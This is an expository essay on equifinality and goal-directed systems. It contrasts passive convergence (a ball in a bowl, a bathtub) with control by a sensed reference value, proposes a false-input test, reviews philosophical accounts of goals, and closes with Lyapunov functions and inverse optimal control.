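# Equifinality without a comparator: how systems reach the same end state without a goal

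## Attractors, comparators and the tests that tell them apart

Equifinality is the property of reaching the same end state from different starting states or by different routes. The word comes from the biologist Hans Driesch and, after him, Ludwig von Bertalanffy, the founder of general systems theory. A ball released anywhere on the inside of a bowl ends up at the bottom. In a house with both heating and cooling, a thermostat set to 20 degrees brings a room to 20 whether it started at 12 or at 28. The ball also rolls back down after a push up the side, and the room returns to 20 after someone opens a window for ten minutes.

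A room with a thermostat and a ball in a bowl reach their end states differently. The thermostat contains a thermometer, and the heating depends on what the thermometer reads. Gravity and the slope under the ball bring it to rest at the bottom of the bowl, without anything measuring its position. Other systems are much harder to sort, such as an embryo that grows to normal proportions after an injury, or an arm that comes to rest at the same angle wherever it started. Someone who watches only where such a system ends up cannot tell whether a sensed value helped bring it there.

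An attractor is a state, or a set of states, that a system moves into from nearby states and then stays in. Its basin of attraction is all the starting states from which the system ends there. The bottom of the bowl is an attractor, and its basin is every point inside the rim. An egg box has a dozen attractors, and a marble ends in whichever hollow's basin it started in. The set temperature is also an attractor for the room with the thermostat, and the power of the furnace limits its basin. The term "attractor" therefore describes where a system ends up, whatever mechanism takes it there.

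A disturbance is an outside influence that pushes a system away from its end state. In passive convergence, a system settles into an attractor through forces or rules that don't depend on sensing its state. In control, a system senses a quantity and uses the reading to keep that quantity near a particular value, called the reference value.

Yin (2013), in *Restoring Purpose in Behavior*, describes how a thermostat works. A sensor registers the room temperature. A comparator, which is a distinct part, computes the difference between the sensed value and a reference value. An output stage turns this difference, called the error, into heat. If the dial is set to 25 and the room is at 10, the heating runs until the error is gone. A fire in the bedroom or snow on the roof affects the device only through the temperature at the sensor. A person chooses the thermostat's reference value, but Yin holds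 that an organism's reference values are its own, and that this is the chief difference between organisms and existing machines. This report uses the term "reference value" regardless of where the value comes from.

Feedback is a broader notion than control. FBSwiki's *Introduction*, a textbook's companion page, defines feedback in engineering as two or more systems connected so that each influences the other. Feedback is negative when a deviation sets off changes that shrink it. The bowl fits this description nearly as well as the thermostat, since the ball's position determines the slope it meets and the slope moves the ball back. Weinberger's *Homeostasis and Causal Control* (2025) makes a similar point with a bathtub whose tap is running and whose drain is open. Deeper water raises the pressure and speeds the outflow, so the level stops changing once outflow equals inflow. If the drain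 is widened, the outflow jumps, then falls back to exactly its old rate as the level sinks. The bathtub has negative feedback without anything like a thermostat's thermometer or dial, so finding negative feedback in a system does not show that the system controls anything.

### Purpose as control by error

The modern argument about goal-directed behavior starts with a short wartime essay, *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943). Norbert Wiener, a mathematician, and Julian Bigelow, an engineer, had been trying to build a device that would predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell arrived (Pickering, *The Birth of Cybernetics*). With the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth, they then set out to rescue teleology, the explanation of things by the ends they serve. Teleology had a bad name because it seemed to require a cause that comes later than its effect.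 The essay dropped that requirement by calling behavior teleological when negative feedback controls it, meaning that the difference between the object's present state and the final state steers what the object does. That difference exists in the present, so the cause does not have to come after its effect.

A torpedo with a target-seeking mechanism counts as purposeful, but a clock does not, because its orderly motion leads to no final condition. The ball in the bowl is presumably excluded earlier, because the classification first considers the source of the energy. Behavior is passive when all its energy comes from the immediate input, as with a thrown object.

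Rosenblueth and colleagues conceded one weakness of their scheme, which is that "purposeful" is vague, since it means only that an observer may interpret the behavior as directed to a goal. Another weakness is that they wrote that all purposeful behavior may be considered to require negative feedback, but also allowed for purposeful behavior without it, such as a snake's strike, which is too fast for the snake to correct by sight on the way.

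Their method has a more serious problem. They proposed to study an object by comparing its inputs and outputs, leaving its internal structure aside. But "the error controls the behavior" is a claim about what drives the object. Whether comparing inputs and outputs can establish that claim depends on which inputs the experimenter varies, and varying only the pushes on the object is not enough.

### Controlling a reading

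William Powers, who built a theory of behavior out of control engineering, thought that the founders of cybernetics had described the control loop from the wrong point of view. Engineers care about a machine's effects on the world, so they speak of controlling its output. Powers (1978) argued in *Quantitative Analysis of Purposive Systems* that a control system controls what it senses, and varies its output however it must to keep the sensed signal matched to a reference signal. For Powers, a purpose is such a reference signal. He blamed much of the confusion on a diagram of Wiener's that showed the reference signal as an "input" arriving from outside. That suits a machine whose user sets the reference with a dial, but psychologists and biologists took the input for a stimulus.

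In one of Powers's examples, a helmsman remembers that magnetic north lies west of true north, so he holds the compass several degrees east of the intended course. An observer who knows only the intended course sees an error, even though the reading is exactly where the helmsman wants it. This is what Powers meant by controlling a perception. The system controls a signal, and the world comes out as intended only to the extent that the signal tracks it.

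He backed the claim with experiments in which a subject held a stick that moved a bar of light up and down a screen, while a computer added a smoothly varying random disturbance that the subject could not see. Practiced subjects kept the bar within about 2 percent of full scale. The stick's movements mirrored the hidden disturbance, with correlations normally above 0.99. Their correlation with the bar's position, the only thing the subject could react to, was normally below 0.1.

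In a later version four bars moved at once, each with its own disturbance, and the one stick affected all of them. Powers asked the subject to hold any single bar steady. To find out which one, he calculated how much each bar would wander if the subject were not opposing its disturbance, and looked for the bar that wandered far less. As a check he considered indispensable, he then covered the steady bar with a strip of cardboard, and it stopped being steady. Covering the others had no effect.

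The cardboard matters because a steep bowl nearly meets one definition of control. Powers (1994), in *Perceptual Control Theory at 40*, defines control as acting on a variable, amid other unpredictable influences of comparable size, "so as to maintain the variable in an arbitrary state." The bowl holds a ball in place against shoves, and whoever puts the bowl down can choose the place. But the ball still rolls to the bottom when a cloth covers the bowl, because nothing in the bowl has to sense where the ball is.

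### Two equations with one solution

A small model makes the problem exact. Let x be some quantity, x′ its rate of change, and k a positive number that fixes how fast things happen. A passive system obeys

x′ = −k(x − x₀)

where x₀ is its resting point. This describes a ball creeping through syrup near the bottom of a bowl. It also describes an unheated shed in a place where the air is always at 20 degrees. A controller with a sensor obeys

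x′ = k(r − s)

where r is the reference value and s is the sensor's reading of x. Think of a room whose heating and cooling run in proportion to the gap between dial and thermometer. (Many household thermostats switch fully on or off, which complicates the arithmetic and leaves the point alone.)

Suppose the sensor is accurate, so that s = x, and suppose r = x₀. Then k(r − s) becomes k(x₀ − x), which is the passive equation again. Both systems follow

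x(t) = x₀ + (x(0) − x₀)e^(−kt)

from every starting point. With k at 0.5 per hour and both resting points at 20 degrees, a shed and a room that start at 12 will both stand at about 18.9 four hours later. No record of their temperatures, however long or precise, tells them apart.

One test is to add a constant push d to each equation, such as sunshine that warms both buildings by 1 degree per hour. The shed comes to rest where −k(x − x₀) + d = 0, which is at x₀ + d/k, and the room comes to rest at r + d/k. Both temperatures are 22 degrees. A larger k reduces the shift equally in both buildings, so when k is 5 per hour, they each stop at 20.2. Neither resistance to a push nor the strength of that resistance distinguishes control from passive convergence.

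Now leave the buildings alone and tamper with the thermometer, so that it reads too high by an amount b. The reading is s = x + b, and the controller obeys

x′ = k(r − x − b)

which comes to rest at x = r − b. With r = 20 and b = 3, the room settles at 17 degrees, at which point the thermometer reads 20. The shed stays at 20. Its equation contains no s, and an experimenter can hang any number of faulty thermometers in it without changing anything. This is the false-input test: change what a system senses, leave the real state alone, and see whether the behavior follows the reading or the state. Engineers know the effect as a nuisance, and FBSwiki lists among the drawbacks of feedback that it can carry sensor noise into a system. Here the nuisance is the evidence.

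Some controllers also add up their error over time and add a correction proportional to the running total to their output. Such a controller cancels the constant push too, because the total keeps changing until the reading equals r. Weinberger gives a car's cruise control as an example. With an accurate sensor, the system returns to exactly 20 in the sunshine, but with the false reading it still settles at 17.

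The passive equation contains no sensor, because an experimenter must be able to alter a sensor's reading of x while leaving x alone, and the slope of the bowl doesn't allow this. In an example from Powers that does, a heavy child and a light child sit on a seesaw, and an adult presses on the light child's end to keep the board level. The only link from the board to the adult is reflected light, which exerts no measurable force, and the adult's own stored energy does the work. An experimenter could therefore change the angle of the board without touching it, by giving the adult distorting glasses. The bowl has no such link to alter, since reshaping the slope changes the force on the ball, just as a push would.

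In the controller's equation, a sensor error b of 3 degrees has the same effect as actually cooling the room at a rate of kb, or 1.5 degrees per hour. Yet the experimenter only warmed a thermometer slightly, which if anything adds heat to the room. It is hard to explain how such a negligible disturbance could have a large effect, in the direction the false reading predicts, unless the system is acting on the reading.

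The test has to be combined with others because it can mislead in both directions. A null result is weak evidence of passivity, since a system with several sensors may keep working when one gives a false value, and the experimenter may have tampered with a sensor unrelated to the quantity under study. A positive result doesn't prove regulation either. A smoke alarm, for example, responds to false readings without keeping anything near a set value.

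### Five questions

An investigator can put the following questions to any system that seems to head for an end.

1. Does it reach one end from many starts? The ball and the thermostat both do, within their basins.

2. Does it return after a push? Again both do. Even exact recovery from a lasting change does not prove that there is a sensor, as the outflow of the bathtub shows.

3. Does it use other means when one is blocked? Philosophers who write about goals call this plasticity, a term that also takes in the first question, and they call the return after a push persistence. An ordinary thermostat with a broken furnace does nothing else to warm the house. Powers's subjects did better. When he altered the relation between stick and bar, their hand movements changed to suit, the bar stayed about as steady as before, and most of them noticed no difference.

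4. Does it follow a false reading? The room does and the shed does not. Covering a sensor, as Powers did with his cardboard, is a cruder form of the same question. It can show that the sensor matters, whereas a false value also predicts where the system should end up.

5. Is there a distinct comparator? Behavior cannot settle this one. The controller's k(r − s) is the same quantity as kr − ks, and an engineer could build it in that second form, with a heater that always adds 10 degrees per hour and a cooler that removes half a degree per hour for every degree on the thermometer. The room settles at 20, and at 17 when the thermometer reads 3 degrees too high, exactly as before. But no part of the apparatus subtracts one value from another, and no part holds the number 20. To learn whether a system has a comparator, someone has to open it up and look.

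## A ball in a bowl: the objection that equifinality finds purpose everywhere

Finding a comparator requires looking inside the system. In the mid-twentieth century, several writers hoped to identify goal-directed systems from the pattern of their behavior alone. Gerd Sommerhoff (1950) looked for behavior that changes flexibly with respect to a target, and Richard Braithwaite (1953) looked for movement toward a goal under a variety of circumstances. The philosopher Ernest Nagel used two criteria, plasticity and persistence.

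*The property of goal-directedness* (Tugby 2024) defines plasticity and persistence. A system is plastic with respect to an outcome if it reaches that outcome from different starting positions or along different causal paths. It is persistent if, within some range of disturbances, it makes compensating changes that keep it on a path to the outcome. A falcon shows both, since it heads for its prey from wherever it starts and corrects its flight when the prey moves. Nagel's example was the blood of mammals, which stays at about 90 percent water. The kidneys remove water from the blood and the muscles release water into it. When the animal drinks or sweats, both rates change in the direction that restores the concentration.

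These definitions don't refer to a mind or a future cause, so they apply to a kidney or a torpedo as readily as to a falcon. They don't mention origins either, so on this view, as Tugby notes, a system that came about by accident could still have a goal if it behaved in the right way.

A marble in a bowl meets both criteria, and so does a damped pendulum in gusts of wind. In *Goal-directed systems and the good*, the philosopher Mark Bedau calls this the equilibrium problem. An account of goal-directedness has to exclude the marble and the pendulum while keeping the kidneys and muscles. Nagel conceded that plasticity and persistence occur in nearly every process that restores an equilibrium.

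Nagel refused to accept that the marble has a goal, because a concept that applies to almost everything distinguishes nothing. Bedau adds that this view would also assign the wrong goals to broken regulators. A faulty thermostat that reliably holds a house at 12 degrees would have 12 degrees as its goal, even though that temperature results from a fault.

### Six repairs

Nagel thought that the marble was too simple to have a goal, so he added a requirement to exclude it. The variables that govern a goal-directed system must be independent, meaning that, within limits, any value of one can occur with any value of the others at the same moment. He left it unclear which variables he meant, so Bedau worked through the possible readings and some later amendments.

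On the plainest reading, at least two independent variables must govern the system, which excludes an idealized marble or pendulum. But a pendulum passes this test if its bob hangs from a rubber band whose length changes with the local temperature, or if the whole pendulum hangs from a balloon, so that gravity on the bob weakens slightly as the balloon rises with changes in air pressure. Temperature and air pressure can't be derived from gravity, so both pendulums have two independent variables, but neither has gained a goal. A marble in a bowl floating on a pond also passes, as do most real pendulums, because air resistance and other influences act on them.

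Temperature and air pressure only interfere with these pendulums, so perhaps the independent variables should be ones that bring the system back, as the kidneys and the muscles do. Bedau's counterexample is a pendulum with a steel bob and a magnet beneath it. Gravity and magnetism are independent, and both return the bob to its resting point, but adding the magnet doesn't give the pendulum a goal.

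A defender might require the restoring variables to be coordinated, which would exclude the magnetic pendulum because gravity and the magnet don't work together. But this condition also excludes Nagel's own example, in which the kidneys and the muscles each respond to the concentration of water in the blood but not to each other.

Another idea is to require that the forces that deflect a system be independent of the forces that restore it. Physical law links the two in a pendulum, which is why Nagel excluded it. But a good regulator also links them, so this condition would rule out the best controllers first. Powers's practiced subjects, for instance, moved the stick in almost exact opposition to the hidden disturbance.

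Nagel then amended the condition in reply to the philosopher Andrew Woodfield. The forces may balance, as long as the system's own organization, and not the laws of nature alone, produces the balance. An engine governor qualifies because it stops regulating once someone disconnects it. Bedau replies that the marble in the bowl qualifies too. If someone shatters the bowl, the marble no longer returns, so the balance depended on the system's structure. The same is true of any equilibrium system that someone can take apart.

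The last proposal, from Robert Van Gulick, is that the causal connection between deflection and restoration must not be simple and direct. Bedau responds by imagining an increasingly elaborate pendulum. Its steel bob hangs by a rubber band from a balloon, above an electromagnet, and this whole pendulum hangs from the bob of a second one. The apparatus sits in a gravity-free chamber whose temperature varies with the number of vehicles on the Golden Gate Bridge, and a distant waterfall powers the magnet. The causal connections are now very indirect, but the apparatus is still a pendulum.

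Bedau concludes that a system's causal dynamics never determine whether it has a goal. His examples support a narrower conclusion, because none of the six conditions involves sensing. The last pendulum has something like a sensor that counts vehicles, and a false count would change the length of the rubber band. But no part of the pendulum measures the bob's position, so nobody could make the bob settle in the wrong place by falsifying that measurement. Requiring the return to depend on a measurement of the system's own state would exclude all of Bedau's pendulums and bowls. It would still include the kidneys and muscles, so long as they act on a signal that an experimenter could falsify without changing the blood.

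In a note, Bedau says that accounts based on internal structure, such as negative feedback loops, lead to analogous conclusions, but he doesn't work through a case there. The bathtub supports his claim about feedback in general, but the argument still has to be made for control by a sensed reading. That argument would have to concern purpose, because a critic can grant that a thermostat reaches its end state differently from a bowl and still deny that either has a goal.

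### Purpose by degrees

The biologist Daniel McShea accepts part of the conclusion that Nagel wanted to avoid. *Resolving teleology's false dilemma* (Babcock and McShea 2023) defends a theory in which a goal-directed thing moves inside a larger physical structure, a field, that directs it. A bacterium swims up a chemical gradient, for example, and a billiard ball over a pocket falls because it is in a gravitational field. Plasticity and persistence follow from the size of the field, because the gradient is present wherever the bacterium starts and wherever a collision sends it. Babcock and McShea argue that the direction always comes from outside, since a bacterium without a gradient has nothing to orient it.

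Babcock and McShea also require some freedom to depart from the path. A ball in a funnel has a little, because bumps in the surface can deflect it, so they call it "to some degree teleological." A ball in a tube barely wider than itself has almost none, so it does not qualify. They admit that their verdict on the funnel is counterintuitive.

This account treats gravity and the chemical gradient alike, but gravity pulls on any ball, while the gradient steers only a bacterium whose receptors and flagella work. Babcock and McShea grant that this internal machinery is crucial. A bacterium can also climb a gradient of something useless to it, and nothing comparable happens to a ball in a funnel.

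Bacteria did exactly that in an experiment that McShea used for another purpose. Lee and McShea (2020), in *Operationalizing Goal Directedness*, set aside the search for a definition and turned persistence and plasticity into numbers. Persistence is

P = (G/N − R)/(1 − R)

where N is the number of moves an entity makes, G is the number that bring it closer to the goal, and R is the chance that a random move would do so. If an entity can move freely along a line, R is one half. Random motion then scores 0, and motion that always approaches the goal scores 1. R has to be worked out separately near walls, because they limit the available moves. Plasticity is

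Q = 1/S

where S is the slope of the line that relates the length of the path to the starting distance. An entity that always goes straight to the goal travels one extra unit for each extra unit of distance, so S is 1 and Q is 1. Wandering makes the slope steeper and Q smaller.

Their first demonstration used recordings of *E. coli* in a narrow channel with a steady gradient of MeAsp, an attractant the bacteria cannot metabolize. *E. coli* swim in straight runs broken by tumbles that reorient them at random, with longer runs when the concentration is rising. Lee and McShea divided the channel into bands and noted each bacterium's position along it every half second. In a typical band, 13,748 of 26,303 moves went up the gradient, or 52.3 percent, which gives a persistence of 0.045. Most of the channel gave values around 0.04. To measure plasticity, they drew a finish line across the channel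 and compared path length with starting distance for the bacteria that reached it. The slope of path length against starting distance was 1.40 for one finish line and 1.99 for another, so Q was 0.71 and 0.50.

In their second demonstration, Lee and McShea hid a heat source at a random place under a metal plate marked with a grid of 17 by 9 points, about 2.5 centimeters apart. A person started at the center and moved one finger along the grid lines until it reached the source, 40 times in all, with the source in a new place each time. On average the subject began to feel the heat about four units away. Persistence was between 0.39 and 0.48 within that range, and between 0.09 and 0.26 from four to twelve units. Beyond twelve units there are too few data to use, and the only perfect score, 1.00, comes from two moves. The slope for plasticity was 5.67, so Q was 0.18.

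Lee and McShea conclude that goal-directedness comes in degrees and has at least two partly independent components, because the bacteria scored low on persistence and fairly high on plasticity, while the person did the reverse. They decline to compare the species because the setups had so little in common. The person's low plasticity score is also partly due to the grid, since Lee and McShea measured starting distance in a straight line but path length in grid steps. For a source three units across and four up, the distance is 5 and the shortest path is 7, so even a perfect searcher would have scored below 1.

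The ball in the bowl can take the same tests. Let it creep through syrup, as in the passive equation x′ = −k(x − x₀), so that it never overshoots. Every move then brings it closer to the bottom, which means that G = N, and

P = (1 − R)/(1 − R) = 1

whatever R is, as long as it is less than 1. In a round bowl the ball also takes the straightest path down. Draw a small circle around the bottom as a finish line, and the length of the path to it, seen from above, equals the starting distance. The slope is 1, so Q = 1. The ball gets a perfect score on both measures, ahead of the bacteria and the person.

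The persistence score depends on friction, which has nothing to do with goals. Without friction, the ball would roll through the bottom and up the other side. Over whole swings it would spend half its time approaching the bottom and half moving away, so with R at one half it would score 0. Putting the same ball and bowl in syrup raises the score to 1.

None of this refutes the measures, because Lee and McShea state that the measures cannot identify a goal-directed system. They designed them for systems that people already agree are goal-directed, and the measures could show, for instance, whether bacteria become more persistent in a steeper gradient. But the measures do express the equilibrium problem in numbers. Persistence and plasticity record how directly a system gets somewhere and how reliably it moves that way. They don't record what makes it do so, and better data on the same behavior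 wouldn't show this either.

### Attractors far from equilibrium

A marble at rest at the bottom of a bowl has lost its energy of motion as heat, and it will stay there without any further supply of energy. A candle flame keeps its shape only while wax and oxygen come in and heat and gases go out. In *The Meaning and Origin of Goal-Directedness*, Heylighen uses this contrast to define a goal as an attractor that is far from equilibrium. Being an attractor explains equifinality, plasticity and persistence, since the system's dynamics automatically compensate for any disturbance that leaves it in the same basin. The restriction to systems far from equilibrium excludes the marble and the damped pendulum. It also allows more than one possible end, whereas a simple thermodynamic system, according to Principia Cybernetica Web, has a single attractor, the state of maximum entropy.

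This is the most promising repair that uses only the terms of dynamics, and it separates some of the earlier examples correctly. The unheated shed drifts toward equilibrium with the air around it, whereas a heated room in winter does not.

The bathtub with the running tap and the open drain shows that the restriction is too weak to separate control from passive convergence. The water level stays steady only because water keeps flowing through the tub, and it climbs back after someone removes a bucketful. The bathtub therefore has an attractor maintained by a constant flow, but it senses nothing. The same is true of a cold room with an electric heater running at constant power. The room warms until it loses heat as fast as the heater supplies it, and it returns to that temperature after someone opens a window and closes it again.

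García-Valdecasas (2021), in *On the naturalisation of teleology*, reaches a similar conclusion from biology. He argues against theories that trace the purposes of organisms to self-organization, because he thinks dynamics far from equilibrium are not teleological in themselves. In one of his examples, molecule A speeds up the production of B, B that of C, and C that of A. This set of chemicals produces more of itself and resists disturbance, but the new molecules are not the same ones as the old, and the process does not run for the sake of anything. He suggests that there would be as good a case for attributing purpose to snow crystals. In his view, purpose requires an individual that acts on its own behalf and benefits from what it does.

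Heylighen might not see the chemical cycle as an objection. He argues that resilient attractors tend to form in complex networks of reactions, and that the self-maintaining organizations they produce can serve as an abstract model of the first goal-directed systems. García-Valdecasas offers the cycle as a clear case without a purpose, but it is close to what Heylighen describes as the origin of purpose. The two disagree about whether a beneficiary matters, and no fact about the reactions would settle that. In *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, Barandiaran and Rama propose a position between these two. They treat goals as temporary attractors and tie them to the way an organism maintains its own organization of sensing and movement, which a bathtub does not do.

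### Laws and programs

The evolutionary biologist Ernst Mayr distinguished goal-directed processes from others by what gives them their direction. A falling rock and a cooling piece of iron reach an end by natural law, and Mayr called such processes teleomatic. Teleonomic processes, such as migration, courtship or the growth of an embryo, are directed by a built-in program, which in organisms is chiefly genetic. *Goal Attributions in Biology* (Okasha, 2022) explains that Mayr relied on the program to avoid backward causation. The program exists before the process starts and encodes its end, so the end does not have to cause anything that comes before it. Mayr held that the program gives the process its goal and that negative feedback only makes the process more precise.

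Mayr's division excludes the marble, but Nagel objected that a knee jerk is programmed in Mayr's sense and has no goal. He added that if Mayr excluded automatic processes consistently, he would have to exclude the workings of a clock, which he wanted to count as goal-directed. (Rosenblueth and colleagues had classed the clock as not goal-directed.) Nagel's chief complaint was that nobody can observe the program, so people must be judging goals by some other sign. Okasha rejects that argument because how people recognize a thing is a separate question from what makes it that thing.

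Okasha himself objects that the genome is not much like a program. Whether a gene is active often depends on triggers in the environment, so it is hard to see how a fixed set of instructions could start and steer the whole process. In *Mistakes in action*, Hill, Oderberg and colleagues (2025) argue that we should not define goal-directedness in a way that settles in advance which mechanism researchers will find, since some bird species sing from a genetic program and others learn their songs. This objection is weaker than it seems, because Mayr also allowed for "open" programs that experience can modify. But the more mechanisms count as open programs, the less the word "program" excludes.

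A system can also follow a program without sensing the conditions it affects. A lawn sprinkler on a timer waters the grass even in the rain, because it has no sensor for how wet the ground is. So knowing that a system has a program is little help in predicting whether it will correct for a disturbance.

Beni and Friston (2024) rework Mayr's categories in terms of generative models, the internal models a system uses to predict what it will sense. They grade kinds of goal-directedness by how far in time the model extends. The ball would then differ from the falcon by having no model, or only a very shallow one, but this leaves open when a physical system has a model at all.

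### Benefits and mistakes

Bedau thinks the marble has no goal because its return to the bottom of the bowl does no good to anyone or anything. A woodpecker benefits from finding grubs, and people benefit from an engine that holds its speed. To test the idea, he imagines two ways of giving the marble and bowl a purpose. In one, a creature has an organ made of a marble-like object in a bowl-like cavity, which gives it a sense of balance. In the other, people set the bowl on a surface and use the marble's behavior to tell how stable the surface is. The marble moves as it did before, but it now has a function and belongs to a goal-directed system. Bedau infers that the original system lacked a role for value.

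He considers the reply that the creature and the person make the difference because they are complicated. He answers that a solar system is also complicated and can contain a simple equilibrium system without either having a goal. That rules out complexity, but unlike a solar system, the creature and the person sense where the marble is and act on it. An organ of balance is useless unless something in the creature detects the marble's position. Both examples therefore add a benefit and a sensor together, so they cannot show which of the two matters.

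Suppose a marble always rolls back over a hole in the bottom of a boat and keeps the water out. Its return benefits the crew, but the marble is still only settling, not pursuing a goal. Bedau can accept this because he proposes value as a necessary condition for goal-directedness, not a sufficient one. He also counts the condition as met if an appropriate person believed or intended that the system would be of value, so a thermostat left running in an abandoned house can still have a goal.

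The account also needs a way to say what can benefit. For Bedau, something is good for a thing only if that thing has interests that do not depend on what anyone else values. Water is good for a plant. The vortex in a draining bathtub also needs a steady supply of water to exist, but the water is not good for it because a vortex has no interests. Bedau says that explaining why plants have interests and vortices don't would take a theory of value, which he does not offer.

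The question of value is separate from the one the false-input test answers. Two thermostats with the same wiring respond to a warmed sensor in the same way, whoever benefits. Hill and colleagues, however, connect the two questions. They hold that goal-directed action is the kind that can go right or wrong, and they trace many of its mistakes to how organisms detect things. Platelets start a blood clot when a vessel is damaged, but they have no receptor for damage. Instead, a short sequence of amino acids on collagen, which the damage exposes, activates them. Hill and colleagues call such a stand-in a marker. Mistakes and mimicry are possible because a marker and what it indicates can each occur without the other, and because an imitation of the marker can set off the same response.

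On this view, the marble cannot make a mistake because nothing represents the bottom of the bowl. The marble is moved directly by the slope it is on. As the smoke alarm showed, though, responding to a marker is not enough for control. Hill and colleagues therefore add markers that end an action to those that start it. They look at satiety, which stops an animal from feeding. This response depends on some reading of what the animal has already achieved.

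### Goals that observers supply

The remaining possibility is that the marble and the kidneys differ mainly in how people see them. Bedau considers a simple version, in which an equilibrium system has a goal if someone takes an interest in its end state. He rejects it because goals would then depend on the existence of humans, and because undiscovered organisms have goals that nobody cares about. Also, caring whether a marble returns to the bottom of the bowl does not give the marble a goal.

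Okasha discusses a more careful version of the objection, that goal-directed processes may have nothing in common except that they all strike people as resembling the conscious pursuit of an aim. He gives three reasons to take this seriously. First, biologists do not use "goal-directed" as a technical term in the way they use "function." Second, philosophers apply the term to very different processes, and a researcher who knows how a tadpole becomes a frog learns nothing from that about how a salmon finds its native stream. Third, psychologists have found that people tend from an early age to see purpose where there is none.

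Bedau's objections are weaker against this version, because someone who holds that observers project goals onto nature already accepts that there would be no goals without observers. Okasha also describes a spider that seems to justify the suspicion that we project them. *Portia* spiders make detours around obstacles to reach their prey, even when they lose sight of it on the way, and they appear to survey the route beforehand. This looks like planning, and it is plasticity by any standard. But experiments showed that the spider chooses its direction at each moment according to whether there are horizontal lines in its field of view.

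The experiments on *Portia* undermine one description of the spider, but they also establish what it responds to, which doesn't depend on how anyone sees it. Similarly, a room with a faulty thermometer settles at the wrong temperature whether or not an observer thinks the room has a goal. Observers may supply the word "goal," but the room still differs from the shed.

Okasha argues that if goal-directed processes form a real class, they must share something internal, because behavior does not determine a system's goal. He draws on cases of failure as well as on the marble. In an example from the philosopher Israel Scheffler, which Tugby also discusses, a cat crouches at a mousehole and no mouse appears. Nothing in the crouching shows that the cat is after a mouse rather than a bird. One can add that the cat would have chased a mouse if one had come out, but Tugby finds that the obvious definitions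 built on such conditionals either meet counterexamples or become empty. Criteria based on successful behavior therefore count the marble as goal-directed, since it always reaches the bottom, but have trouble including the cat, which may never catch anything.

Okasha thinks the best candidate for the shared feature is an inner state that represents the end state and helps to bring it about. The system might compare this inner state with its actual state and then change the actual one. Such a system has a comparator with a reference value, as a thermostat with a dial does. The rewired room, with its constant heater and a cooler that follows the thermometer, fits this description less well because no part of it stores a target of 20 degrees. One could say that the heater's fixed rate represents 20 degrees, given the cooler it works against. Whether it does depends on what it takes for a physical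 state to represent something, which Okasha calls a difficult question.

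## A damped pendulum: how any stable system can be described as a minimizer

The rewired room stores no target of 20 degrees, but an engineer can easily write down a quantity that it always reduces, the square of the difference between its temperature and 20 degrees. A damped pendulum also reduces a quantity as it comes to rest, and so does almost everything else that settles. If reducing a quantity were enough to represent an end state, Okasha's difficult question would have an easy answer, and the room would have a goal, but so would the pendulum.

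### The pendulum's energy

Let θ be the angle between a pendulum and the vertical, so that θ = 0 when it hangs straight down, and let ω be the rate at which the angle changes. A pendulum swinging in air obeys

θ′ = ω

ω′ = −a sin θ − cω

where a is the strength of gravity divided by the pendulum's length, and c is a positive number that measures friction. The term −a sin θ pulls the bob back toward the bottom, and −cω opposes whatever motion it has. Apart from a constant factor, the pendulum's energy is

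E = ½ω² + a(1 − cos θ)

where ½ω² is energy of motion and the other term is energy of height, which is 0 at the bottom and 2a at the top. The rate of change of E is

E′ = ωω′ + aω sin θ

and putting in the equation for ω′ gives

E′ = ω(−a sin θ − cω) + aω sin θ = −cω²

The two gravity terms cancel, because gravity only turns height into speed and speed into height. That leaves only the friction term, which is never positive, so the energy never rises.

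The energy stops falling for an instant whenever ω = 0, which happens at the end of each swing. At that instant ω′ = −a sin θ, which is zero only if the bob hangs straight down or balances exactly upright. Anywhere else, gravity sets the bob moving again and the energy keeps falling. For a pendulum one meter long, a is about 9.8, so balancing upright takes an energy of 19.6. A bob released from rest at 60 degrees has only 4.9, so it can never reach the top and must come to rest at the bottom.

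The Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov generalized this method in 1892. A Lyapunov function is a quantity that is lowest at the attractor and never rises as the system moves. The method doesn't require solving the equations of motion. For the pendulum, checking the sign of E′ was enough to show where the bob ends up. Physicists later found an energy function of the same kind for networks that store memories.

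### Why a stable system must have one

Lyapunov showed that a system is stable if a suitable function exists for it. Converse theorems start from stability and prove that such a function exists. José Luis Massera proved an important one in 1949, and Jaroslav Kurzweil extended the result in 1956 to laws of motion that are merely continuous. The simplest version requires that the law of motion be continuous and not change over time, and that the rest point be asymptotically stable, which means that a system starting close to it stays close and eventually approaches it. There is then a smooth function that falls at every moment along every path in the basin until the system is at rest.

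A pendulum without friction does not meet the conditions. It returns to exactly the same state after each full swing, so no quantity that depends only on its state can fall steadily during the swing.

Massera's proof shows how to construct the function. For any starting state, V is the squared distance from the rest point, added up over all future time along the system's path. As the system moves, the part of the path already covered no longer counts, so V falls toward zero. Some systems settle so slowly that this total would be infinite, but Massera showed that a suitable weighting of the distances always makes it finite.

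This recipe requires already knowing the system's paths. V summarizes where the system goes, so it cannot explain why.

Nor is the function unique. Take two quantities that both settle to zero, one twice as fast as the other:

x′ = −x, y′ = −2y

Massera's recipe gives V = x²/2 + y²/4, and its rate of change is

V′ = xx′ + yy′/2 = −x² − y²

But W = x² + 10y² also works, because

W′ = 2xx′ + 20yy′ = −2x² − 40y²

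V and W both fall along every path until x and y are zero, but they rank states differently. At x = 2, y = 0, V is 2 and W is 4. At x = 0, y = 1, V is 0.25 and W is 10. A system trying to reduce V would therefore be better off in the second state, while one trying to reduce W would be better off in the first. Any positive multiple of x² plus any positive multiple of y² also falls along every path, and the system's movements give no reason to prefer one of these functions over another.

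Requiring the system to follow a function's steepest downhill direction does not single out one function, because that direction depends on how distances in x and y are compared. The requirement gives x²/2 + y² if one unit of x counts as the same distance as one unit of y. If y is then measured in units twice as large, the same requirement gives V.

### The shed as an ideal heating policy

Control engineers normally choose a cost and then calculate the policy that keeps it lowest. In 1964 the engineer Rudolf Kalman turned the problem around, and asked for which costs a given policy is the best one. In the simplest case, x is the gap between a system's present state and its resting state, and a policy chooses the rate of change u = x′ at every moment. The cost adds up, over all future time,

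qx² + ru²

where q is the price of being away from the resting state and r is the price of changing quickly. The policy x′ = −kx turns out to be the best one whenever q/r = k². To see this, replace q by rk² and complete the square:

qx² + ru² = r(u + kx)² − 2rkxu

Since u is x′, the product 2xu is the rate at which x² changes. The last term therefore adds up to rkx(0)² under any policy that takes x from its starting value x(0) to zero. A policy can reduce the total only through r(u + kx)², which is zero exactly when u = −kx.

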